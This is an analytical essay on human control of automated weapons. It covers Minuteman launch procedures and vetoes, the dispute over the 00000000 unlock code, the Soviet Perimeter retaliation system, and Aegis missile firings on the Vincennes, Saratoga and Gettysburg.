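In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the current Minuteman III, Wiese quotes an officer who compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. In this comparison, turning the keys afterwards is like pulling the trigger. According to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, one vote can go to any number of the squadron's missiles, but a launch needs two different votes.

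The separated keys physically enforce the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Sandia recommended such a rule, together with coded controls, in an October 1961 report published by the National Security Archive (2022). The rule is mostly procedural. Signs could mark the launch centre as a "no-lone zone", but only the distance between the switches made a second person physically necessary.

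The two officers can check only that the order is genuine, because they have no radar picture of the supposed attack and no way to question the President. They are not there to judge whether a nuclear strike is wise. Wiese reports that the Air Force's screening programme tries to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might fail to turn their keys when they receive one. The officers perform several deliberate human acts, which recent US law on nuclear use also calls for, but the Air Force does not want them to exercise discretion. By contrast, the fighter pilot at the end of the SAGE chain could look at the target and break off.

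Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, carried out the first part of this procedure for real. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a midnight message from the Pentagon telling his crew in Montana to prepare to fire. They opened the safe, took out the keys and authentication codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. Launching required a separate order, so the Pentagon could have its crews prepare and still decide not to fire.

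Blair points out in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that a Minuteman missile has no self-destruct mechanism and cannot be recalled after launch. Any withdrawal of permission therefore has to arrive before the launch.

### Votes and vetoes

Wiese mentions that one launch centre may try to inhibit another crew's launch, and that several centres can override the attempt if the launch is authorised. Without this override, a single disloyal or mistaken crew could block the President's order to a whole squadron.

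Blair describes this veto in more detail, though no official account confirms his description. He writes in Time that after an illicit launch command, the missiles would wait roughly half an hour so that crews could cancel it. If the crews had lost contact with the missiles, they could not cancel the command and the launch would go ahead. This is hard to reconcile with Wiese, who quotes an officer saying that one crew cannot launch by itself. The two may be describing different circumstances, or one of them may be wrong.

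Whoever is right, a broken cable keeps a missile that needs a second vote in its silo, but it doesn't stop one that launches unless somebody objects. The two rules for the invented missile battery differ in much the same way. People who give a vote can take as long as they like, although waiting delays a valid order, whereas a veto has to arrive before time runs out.

Giving more people a veto adds less protection when one fault can cut them all off. Suppose four other centres could each cancel a launch, and each had a 10 per cent chance of being cut off. If the failures were independent, all four would be cut off together once in 10,000 times, but a shared fault would make this more likely. *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported that on 23 October 2010 a hardware problem disrupted the links between launch centres at F. E. Warren Air Force Base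 in Wyoming and 50 missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force. Crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose the fault.

Blair argued that the crews had lost their veto for those 45 minutes. Officials replied that an accidental launch had been impossible. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews had several safety and control systems available throughout and that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. Blair's scenario requires both a broken link and an illicit command with valid codes, and he called it a remote worst case. Still, in giving these general assurances, the officials did not directly answer his narrower question of whether a crew could have cancelled such a command during the outage.

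The Air Force has a separate rule for crews who fall silent. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reports that a crew must answer a prompt every six hours with what amounts to a stand-down signal. If it does not respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin monitoring for a launch command from an aircraft. Other launch centres can respond for the silent crew. The missiles still need a valid launch code, so silence alone cannot launch them.

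Crews once had a much cruder way to stop a launch. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met, so that one more error or malfunction might start the countdown. The crew could prevent an inadvertent launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, they could only send a security team to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it fell in and crushed the missile when the lid blew open. He says that this happened a number of times during the Cold War, for reasons including false indications of a launch in progress. Relying on a truck suggests that the designers had given little thought to stopping a missile that began to launch by itself.

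### The dispute over the eight zeros

Blair's best-known claim is that the unlock code in step 3 was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004) repeated the claim, which eventually led the House Armed Services Committee to ask the Pentagon whether it was true. The military answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

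Blair had been a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, with ten missiles under his crew's control and backup responsibility for 40 more, according to his biography from the National Park Service. So he had first-hand knowledge of the procedure before 1977, though not of the change itself. His 2015 reply to the Air Force offers several pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A 1973 technical manual states that the code switches are normally set to 00000000 | Zeros were the everyday setting |
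| The launch checklist of that time tells a crew member to turn the enable switch, with no step for entering a code | Crews left the zeros in place when launching |
| A 1978 manual adds a step for inserting an unlock code | The procedure had changed by then |
| The 1977 history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, describes removing the enable code from launch centres | Crews had previously held the code themselves |

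The first item alone would prove little, because a combination lock can be set to zero and still need another number to open it. The checklist is stronger evidence, because a crew cannot enter a secret code if the procedure has no step for doing so. The command history, as Blair quotes it, is stronger still. SAC's historians wrote that the command had to remove the code from each centre to end its "independent launch capability", and that the crew would receive the new code in the launch order.

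This passage does not establish that the old code was eight zeros. That claim rests on the manual, the checklist, and the memories of Blair and other former crew members. The Park Service's historical study supports Blair on the narrower point that a launch-enable panel and an unlock code were later additions to the procedure. The Air Force's denial is much less informative. Blair complains that the Air Force showed Congress the new panel in its document without mentioning that SAC had changed the hardware and procedure in 1977.

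He is probably right, and certainly right about what crews could do. The Air Force may have had a technical reason for not calling the zeros a code, but a secret number printed on a card inside the launch centre would have given the crews the same power.

If Blair is right, the enable switch was a technical gate that worked in practice as a procedural rule. The missiles would not accept a launch command until somebody enabled them, but the crews already had everything they needed to do that and were only under orders not to. Wiesner had noted in 1962 that giving the code to the custodian would return a weapon to its earlier state of control. One officer still could not turn both keys, and one crew still needed a second vote, so the all-zero code would not have let one officer acting alone start a war, but it would have left the system without a lock against crews acting together.

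According to Blair, the 1977 change came about because SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, who would serve more often and need to sleep on duty. Many had already been doing so in violation of the two-person rule. SAC decided to permit it, and took the code out of the launch centre to compensate for having only one officer awake.

SAC gave up part of a procedural rule that crews were already breaking and got a technical barrier in return. The remaining rules still depended on crews obeying them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two later cases in which the Air Force punished launch crews for breaking the rule that both officers must be awake while the blast door is open.

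### Weapons that must always and never work

A missile officer quoted in *In Silent Alert* (2013) described the job as making sure that the weapons do not launch when nobody wants them to, and do launch whenever the President wants them to. People who work on nuclear weapons call this the "always/never" problem. It is difficult because most safeguards against unwanted launch add something that can fail when a valid order arrives.

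Some invented numbers illustrate the conflict. Suppose that during one crisis each of five crews has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders, and that an enemy attack would have a 50% chance of destroying each launch centre. Suppose too that the crews act independently and no aircraft can help them.

| Votes needed | Chance of enough crews trying to launch without orders | Chance that too few centres survive to obey a valid order |
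|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in a million billion | 31 in 32 |

Requiring two votes makes the system much safer but moderately less reliable, while requiring all five would make the force almost useless after an attack. If a surviving aircraft can supply one of the two votes, only one centre has to survive, and the risk of failure falls back to 1 in 32.

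If crews need an unlock code from outside, none of them can launch unless the message carrying it arrives, however many launch centres survive. This was the military's main objection to coded locks, and it was a serious one. Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from headquarters, but he argued that any real system of control already needed a way to send a "go" order, and the code could be sent with it.

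Stevens records that Sandia originally called the lock the "Prescribed Action Link", but the armed services insisted on "Permissive", which stressed allowing use. He also recalls extreme resentment of the equipment among some military people in Europe. They had some practical grounds for it, because the early PALs' batteries and chargers began to have reliability problems. For submarine missiles, the Navy objected even to a removable part that the local commander would keep until the decision to fire, as with some of its other weapons, because fitting the part would have reduced readiness too much.

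The Air Force made a similar choice with a bomb for its F-4 fighters on alert in Europe. The bomb had two independent protections against accidental detonation, but one needed a special signal that the ageing F-4 could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead did without that protection for the whole alert, leaving the bombs with only the other one day after day. This choice concerned safety rather than permission, but the services resisted PALs for the same reason.

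For Minuteman, the main American answer was to add more ways of sending the order. SAC kept a general airborne in a command post called Looking Glass, in case an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. From 1963 until the early 1990s, as The War Zone recounts, the Air Force also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order to the missile fields from the edge of space. (The Soviet Union built comparable rockets for Perimeter, a system that delegated the launch decision to duty officers in a bunker.) Each extra sender made a valid order more likely to arrive but also gave the Air Force another set of codes to guard.

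## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitating strike

By the 1970s Soviet planners were worried about a decapitating strike, an attack that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The General Staff, the highest military body, held unlock codes for the missiles so that no lower-ranking commander could start a war. But if the General Staff and the political leaders died together, there might be nobody able to launch the surviving missiles, so the safeguard gave an enemy a reason to strike Moscow first.

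The leaders also had less and less time to decide. They feared that an American Pershing II missile fired from Western Europe could destroy Moscow in about six minutes, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984, spent most of his time in office in a hospital bed and would probably have struggled to make a decision that quickly.

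Soviet engineers began developing Perimeter in 1974. It let the country's leaders arrange in advance for someone else to launch the missiles if they themselves were dead.

### When authority passed to the bunker

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. West Hawaii Today (2012) recounts that he first tested whether a radio signal could get out of a mountain from which commanders might run a nuclear war. The next year he took over Perimeter, then a troubled project, and got it working. He later described its steps to the magazine *Wired*:

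1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and no further signs of attack appear for a while (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shuts down, because officials who can order retaliation are presumably alive.
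4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a bunker.

Hoffman describes three officers in a spherical bunker deep underground. They had standing authorisation to order a launch if certain conditions were met, but there was also a technical control. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the message that switched the system on contained part of the unlock codes, so the bunker's staff could not have assembled a valid launch order without it.

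Accounts differ on who could send the message. Blair says the General Staff could, whereas *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Russian nuclear command, says this required permission from the supreme commander, the country's leader in wartime. Both may be right, if the leader gave permission and the staff sent the message. But if the General Staff could act alone, soldiers could have given standing permission for a nuclear strike without any politician's approval. Blair did claim that the Russian and US militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack.

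### Command rockets and the test of November 1984

Perimeter used command rockets, which carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, to reach the missiles after nuclear explosions had wrecked cables and radio masts. The duty officers in the bunker would send the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles (about 970 km) away. The rockets would then fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews and, according to Blair, so could missiles on trucks.

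The designers had reason to bypass the crews. Beudot writes that in earlier exercises, many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. This is a sensible precaution against a false order, but after a decapitating strike headquarters would be unable to reply.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole chain. As Blair reconstructs it, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to a command rocket, a modified SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test range. The rocket flew within radio range of an SS-18, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and headed for a target area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart, and at first the test seemed unremarkable.

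The test is good evidence that a message from the General Staff could lead to the launch of a real missile that the General Staff had not contacted directly, but it doesn't establish how automatic the system was. The Soviet Union was not under attack, so the organisers must have simulated the explosions or skipped that condition. American sensors could track the missiles but could not detect whether a person at the radio station had pressed a button.

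According to most sources, Perimeter entered service in January 1985, but Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on strategic arms, called it "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. Engineers began flying the command rockets in 1979 and continued testing them until 1986, so much of the hardware existed well before the system went on combat duty. Katayev may have been thinking of the rockets, or he may have misremembered.

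### How automatic was it?

Blair writes that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead, but he also describes a small team at the radio station who would carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Yarynich and Hoffman also place people there. The accounts disagree about whether those people had a choice.

| Witness | How he knew | What he said |
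|---|---|---|
| Yarynich | Worked on the system | The duty officers could refuse to launch |
| Hoffman | Interviews and documents; he quotes Yarynich | Three officers decided, and the Soviets had dropped a fully automatic design |
| Blair | Interviews with Russian designers and operators, with key details confirmed by US officials | A small team followed procedures, and everything else was automatic |
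| Varfolomey Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system would launch all missiles automatically once its sensors triggered it |
| Katayev | Party adviser on strategic arms | It was not completely automatic, and people had to activate it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The Soviets considered an automatic trigger but found it too dangerous |
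| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Designers produced an automatic version, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it |

These witnesses are less independent than they appear in the table. Hoffman relied partly on Yarynich. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also concludes that a human order was necessary, but it acknowledges in its notes that almost no information is available on the Russian command system, and its main sources are Yarynich's writings and a 1995 book by Blair. Surikov's testimony is awkward for Korobushin, because Surikov said that Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic version on Korobushin's advice.

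The rejected design probably explains much of the confusion, because somebody who had seen those plans but not the final system could honestly have described Perimeter as automatic. According to the chapter, in that design the leader would activate Perimeter after the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. The Soviets decided against this partly because the stop order might not work.

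On balance, the testimony suggests that Perimeter's launch process included a human step in the bunker. Blair himself later described the retaliation as "semi-automatic". He had served in a Minuteman crew, which had no discretion either, and that experience may have shaped how he first described the Soviet team.

Hoffman and Yarynich disagreed about whether the Soviet officers would have refused to launch. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would "naturally push the button" once the conditions were met. Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and doubted that they would see any point in launching with half the globe already destroyed. Yarynich knew the system better than Hoffman did, but he had a reason to present his own work as safe. The officers' calls to headquarters during exercises suggest that Soviet crews could hesitate, but in the bunker they would have had no headquarters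 to call.

Perimeter needed a person to switch it on, and most witnesses say it also needed a person to launch the retaliatory strike. The name "doomsday machine" therefore fits it badly. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn invented that idea in 1960 to ridicule the prevailing view of nuclear war. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes his imaginary device as a computer wired to enough bombs to destroy the Earth, which would set them off automatically if the United States were attacked and which nobody could stop.

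### Why silence added permission

Engineers usually design systems to stop what they are doing when they lose contact with the operator. A train with a dead man's switch brakes when the driver lets go of the control, and many drones turn for home when they lose their controller's signal. The invented missile battery could at most keep the permission it had when its cable broke. Perimeter went further by giving the officers in the bunker new authority when the link broke.

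This design makes sense if one expects an enemy to cut the link on purpose. If killing the leadership had disarmed the Soviet missiles, it would have been the best way for an enemy to start a war. With Perimeter, an attacker who destroyed the war room would only have moved the decision to another bunker. But this deters only an enemy who knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

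Other governments have used the same principle with less machinery. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These two conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but people judged whether they were met. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if their government has been destroyed.

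Any system that treats silence from headquarters as a sign of attack has a weakness, because silence has many causes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that Russia's central command system periodically fell into a "loss of regime" mode, in which it could not send commands. From a distant bunker, a headquarters in that state might look like one that had been destroyed. Perimeter therefore acted on silence only if its sensors had also detected an explosion.

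### A false explosion signal and a dead line

The table shows what would happen if a faulty sensor network reported a nuclear explosion near Moscow while Perimeter was on during a crisis. It compares the system as Yarynich described it, the same system without officers, and the rejected design with its timer. The last column assumes that the timer ran without any check of the sensors, since the chapter mentions none.

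| Fault | With duty officers | Same conditions, no officers | Rejected timer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| False explosion signal, links working | Shuts down after a wait | Shuts down after a wait | Leaders can send the stop order |
| Links dead, no explosion signal | No transfer of authority | No launch | Launch when time runs out |
| Both | Officers decide | Launch | Launch when time runs out |

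The timer design looks by far the worst, because one fault both triggers the launch and blocks the order that would prevent it. Removing the officers from Yarynich's version would create a similar problem whenever both faults occurred together. The leaders would be alive and would urgently want to revoke the permission, but they would have no working line to send the order.

The chance that both faults coincide depends on whether they share a cause. In a hypothetical 14-day crisis, suppose each day carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false explosion signal and a 1 in 100 chance of losing all links. If the faults are independent, the chance of both occurring on the same day at least once is about 1 in 7,000. If half of the false signals come from events that also cut the links, the chance rises to about 1 in 140.

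The accidental explosion of a Soviet nuclear warhead could be such an event. It would shake the ground, release radiation and quite possibly destroy communications. The sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but the people who wrote that condition intended it to identify an American attack.

If the officers refused to launch in nine out of ten such cases, they would cut the risk from 1 in 140 to about 1 in 1,400. But a false attack that met all the conditions would look the same on their panel as a real one, so officers who relied on the panel would refuse just as often after a real attack, and Perimeter would hardly be worth having. To tell the difference, they needed information that the machine did not use, such as a civilian radio station still playing music or a telephone line to another city. It is unknown whether the bunker had anything of the kind. The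 officers could at least have waited, and an hour might have been enough for somebody to repair a cable.

Neither Blair nor the chapter mentions a way to call the order back once a command rocket had begun to broadcast it.

### Did Perimeter make leaders less hasty?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against panic. A Soviet leader warned of incoming missiles had a few minutes to choose between launching on a warning that might be false and waiting for an attack that might kill him. With Perimeter, he could instead switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would go ahead without him if the warning was true. He could switch the system off again if the warning was false.

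This argument is good up to a point, since Perimeter replaces an irrevocable decision with one the leader can take back. It also fits Beudot's report that Leonid Brezhnev was terrified of having to order a retaliatory strike.

However, Perimeter protected the launch order, not the missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,398 long-range missile launchers in 1985. If an attack could have destroyed 80% of them (an invented figure), a leader who waited would have had about 280 left. A leader who thought that was enough could wait, but one who didn't would still have wanted to launch early. Beudot presents Perimeter as a departure from launching on warning. This seems too strong, because Soviet forces kept preparing to launch on warning, and Beudot concludes that both sides still rely on it.

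Switching the system on might also have raised tensions. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader would probably have given the advance permission together with the command that put the nuclear forces at maximum readiness. American intelligence might have noticed the rest of that alert and mistaken it for preparation to attack.

No leader is known to have switched Perimeter on in a real crisis. A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 came 16 months before Perimeter entered service. A satellite system reported five American missiles when sunlight on clouds registered as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected the alarm was false and waited for confirmation instead of passing the warning up immediately.

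### Perimeter today

The system remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. By the time the chapter was written, a newer version, Perimeter-RTs, had replaced the original command rockets with modified SS-25s, which could launch only on a human order from the central command post or a reserve post. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergey Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was operational.

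Perimeter's condition is harder to judge. Writing in the 1990s for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, Blair warned that Russia's command networks were years overdue for an overhaul, and asked whether they would "fail safe or deadly". Russian officials denied that the system was weakening. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, presumably because such missiles could hit Russia with very little warning.

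Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, and Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Threats like Medvedev's are weak evidence about the system's equipment. Outsiders still don't know for certain which sensors the system uses, how many officers must agree to a launch, or where the bunker is. Accounts differ, placing the bunker south of Moscow or under one of two mountains in the Urals.

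## Aegis and the firing of missiles from ships

A warship's crew may have to decide several times in a night whether an approaching track is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friend, sometimes with less than two minutes for each, whereas Perimeter's duty officers would have had to decide only once. Aegis helps the crew with a radar that covers every direction and computers that track contacts and control the ship's missiles. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes it as the Navy's first system capable of a "fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare".

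### Orders written in advance

Crews control the automatic functions through doctrine statements, the if-then rules that Montgomery describes, and adjust the conditions to suit the situation. An invented rule might cover any track that is closing, is less than 20 nautical miles (37 km) away, is flying below 500 feet (150 metres) at more than 450 knots (830 km/h), and has sent no reply identifying it as friendly.

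How much control people keep depends on the action that the crew attaches to these conditions. The table simplifies the range.

| Setting | What the computer does with a matching track | What people must do to launch | Result if nobody at the consoles acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays it | Identify it, assign a missile and fire | No launch |
| Partly automatic | Labels it hostile and prepares a missile | Authorise the shot | No launch |
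| Fully automatic | Launches | Nothing | Launch |

The first two settings require authorisation for each action, while the third relies on standing authorisation. A crew could move from the second to the third without changing any condition in the rule, but if the crew were then distracted, the system would fire rather than hold fire.

Other controls limit what any of these settings can do. If the keyed switch that Montgomery describes is set to inhibit, the ship cannot launch its missiles, whatever the doctrine statements contain. An undated Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Group Operations*, lists three "weapon postures" from which a ship cannot shoot until operators take further steps. A weapon can also be in automatic mode but unable to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight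 655* (1988) records that, on the day of the shootdown, one of the close-in guns on the cruiser USS Vincennes was in "auto" with "hold fire" on.

Commanders also have spoken orders for stopping a shot. In US air-defence usage, "cease fire" ends new firing but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles if the equipment allows it. "Break engage" appears from its name to end the engagement of one target. It would not cancel a doctrine statement, so the next track that matched the statement could trigger it again.

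### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the crew's memories differed greatly from the ship's data tapes.

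| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | A new track with a civilian transponder code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing past 7,000 feet | The ship told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles; he agreed, but ordered a warning first |
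| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held off, although his air-warfare adviser asked to fire |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | Climbing from 11,230 to 12,000 feet | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending, and Rogers decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | Climbing through 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles |

The launch took several deliberate acts. The missile supervisor asked the anti-air coordinator to confirm the order "take", was told it was correct, and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". Rogers turned the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet. A story that an operator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons does not appear in the redacted public version of Fogarty's report. The people who authorised the shot did so because they believed several false things about the target.

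The mistaken identification began with the transponder query. The supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the equipment kept reading replies from around the airfield because an operator had to move the reading area by hand. The supervisor attributed a military reply to the airliner. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought the reply could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

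The large displays made the mistake harder to notice. A screen in front of the air-warfare adviser showed the civilian airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was inside it, about 3.4 miles from the centre. Rogers considered this suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the centreline.

The same screens could not show altitude in real time. Somebody had to select the track at a console and read the altitude from a small text display. Even then, nobody could tell from a single reading whether an aircraft was climbing, which is presumably why Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later asked for the words "ascending" or "descending" on the big screens. The adviser had a text display directly in front of him but relied on reports from the operator, who was shouting them by the end. According to the Los Angeles Times'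 *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays.

### Why did the crew think the airliner was descending?

Fogarty brought in Navy medical officers, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack may unconsciously reject data that do not fit that expectation. He also thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling.

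The Navy historian Cox (2018) gives a different explanation in *The Fog of War*. Aegis assigns a number to every track, and ships share these numbers over a data link. The airliner's number was first 4474 and then 4131. The computers reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, somebody told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

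Fogarty had rejected a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but Cox's account concerns somebody asking about the old number, 4474. Fogarty's own timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The tapes show that Flight 655 never reached 390 knots before the missiles hit, but two crew members remembered its speed as 445 or 450. Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), which drew on interviews with Rogers, also found that the data supported him and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

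The track numbers probably explain the wrong speeds. They explain less convincingly why the operator repeatedly reported a falling altitude, since the operator would have had to receive data about the wrong aircraft more than once. Both explanations may be partly right.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, kept coming and did not answer. Crist seems closer to the truth. Rogers had already held off at 20 miles because the ship's sensors had picked up none of the electronic signals he expected from a fighter, so he was still weighing evidence. A correct report of a steady climb might have made him wait again. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have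 fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers.

If Crowe was right, though, the fault lay in how the Navy interpreted the airliner's silence. The ship sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, and the crew took the pilot's failure to reply as a sign of hostility. But the pilot was busy with air traffic control and probably was not monitoring either frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

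The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides saw the track climbing, got no reaction when he pointed a missile radar at it, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself. The missiles hit only about 19 seconds after launch.

### An exercise order on the Saratoga

The aircraft carrier USS Saratoga used Sea Sparrow, a short-range missile with its own launcher and operators. On the evening of 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, an officer in the ship's combat centre decided at short notice to practise an attack on three allied ships that were playing the enemy about three miles away. He did not make sure that the missile crew knew the attack was practice.

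The Naval Safety Command, drawing on the Navy's court of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. At about 23:30 a supervisor woke two missile operators, who were sleeping beside their equipment. They had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night.
2. The operator of the targeting console in the combat centre took his seat at 23:45 and spent several minutes without a headset. Nobody briefed him.
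3. At 23:53 he asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The tactical action officer, who was running the attack, granted it.
4. One of the missile operators asked whether this was the real thing. The console operator told him that it was, without checking with the officers.
5. A crew member went to the launcher, moved its switches from "inhibit" to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate".
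6. At 00:03 the tactical action officer gave the order "free and take". The missile crew pressed "firing authorized" and then the fire button.

Two missiles launched at 00:04. When the console operator reported the launch, the reply was "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles hit the bridge of the Turkish ship Muavenet seventeen seconds after launch, killing five people, including its captain.

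The missile crew had learned that the phrase "arm and tune" came only before a real shot, but neither the tactical action officer nor the weapons coordinator who passed on the permission knew that the crew understood it this way. Nobody in the firing sequence said "exercise". The officers thought they were continuing a simulation, while the operators heard a valid order to prepare for combat.

The inhibit switches and safety plugs were technical gates, and as far as the inquiry found, they worked. The missiles could not leave until a man at the launcher pressed the button, and the court did not blame him. The men at the launcher had no way of telling which ships they were aiming at, and the only person they could speak to in the combat centre was the console operator, who was misinformed.

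The officers who knew it was an exercise had a weaker means of intervening. They could have spoken up at any time in the ten minutes between "arm and tune" and the launch, and the console operator would have relayed the message. Their existing controls were evidently inadequate, because the court recommended new equipment to give them "command by negation", the power to veto a shot from their own positions. A veto switch might not have saved the Muavenet, though, because the officers did not realise that a missile was about to be launched.

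### Two friendly jets over the Red Sea

The Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024. Early on 22 December, local time, it fired two missiles at the carrier's F/A-18 fighters as they came back to land on it. The first crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The second crew accelerated away and watched a missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them.

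The night's fighting had begun with US air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew took the first jet for one of these missiles. Several sources of information that could have corrected them were missing or unreliable:

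- The friend-or-foe system kept failing, and the people on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.
- A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots.
- A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

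Some of the confusion had causes other than equipment. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Its crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed and saw no friendly replies on the screen, so they labelled the two jets "unknown". The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blames a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

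As on the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire. Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had, but the investigators of the 2024 firing judged the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand, which seems a fair distinction. The Navy relieved him a month after the firing. It also found that the friend-or-foe fault affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

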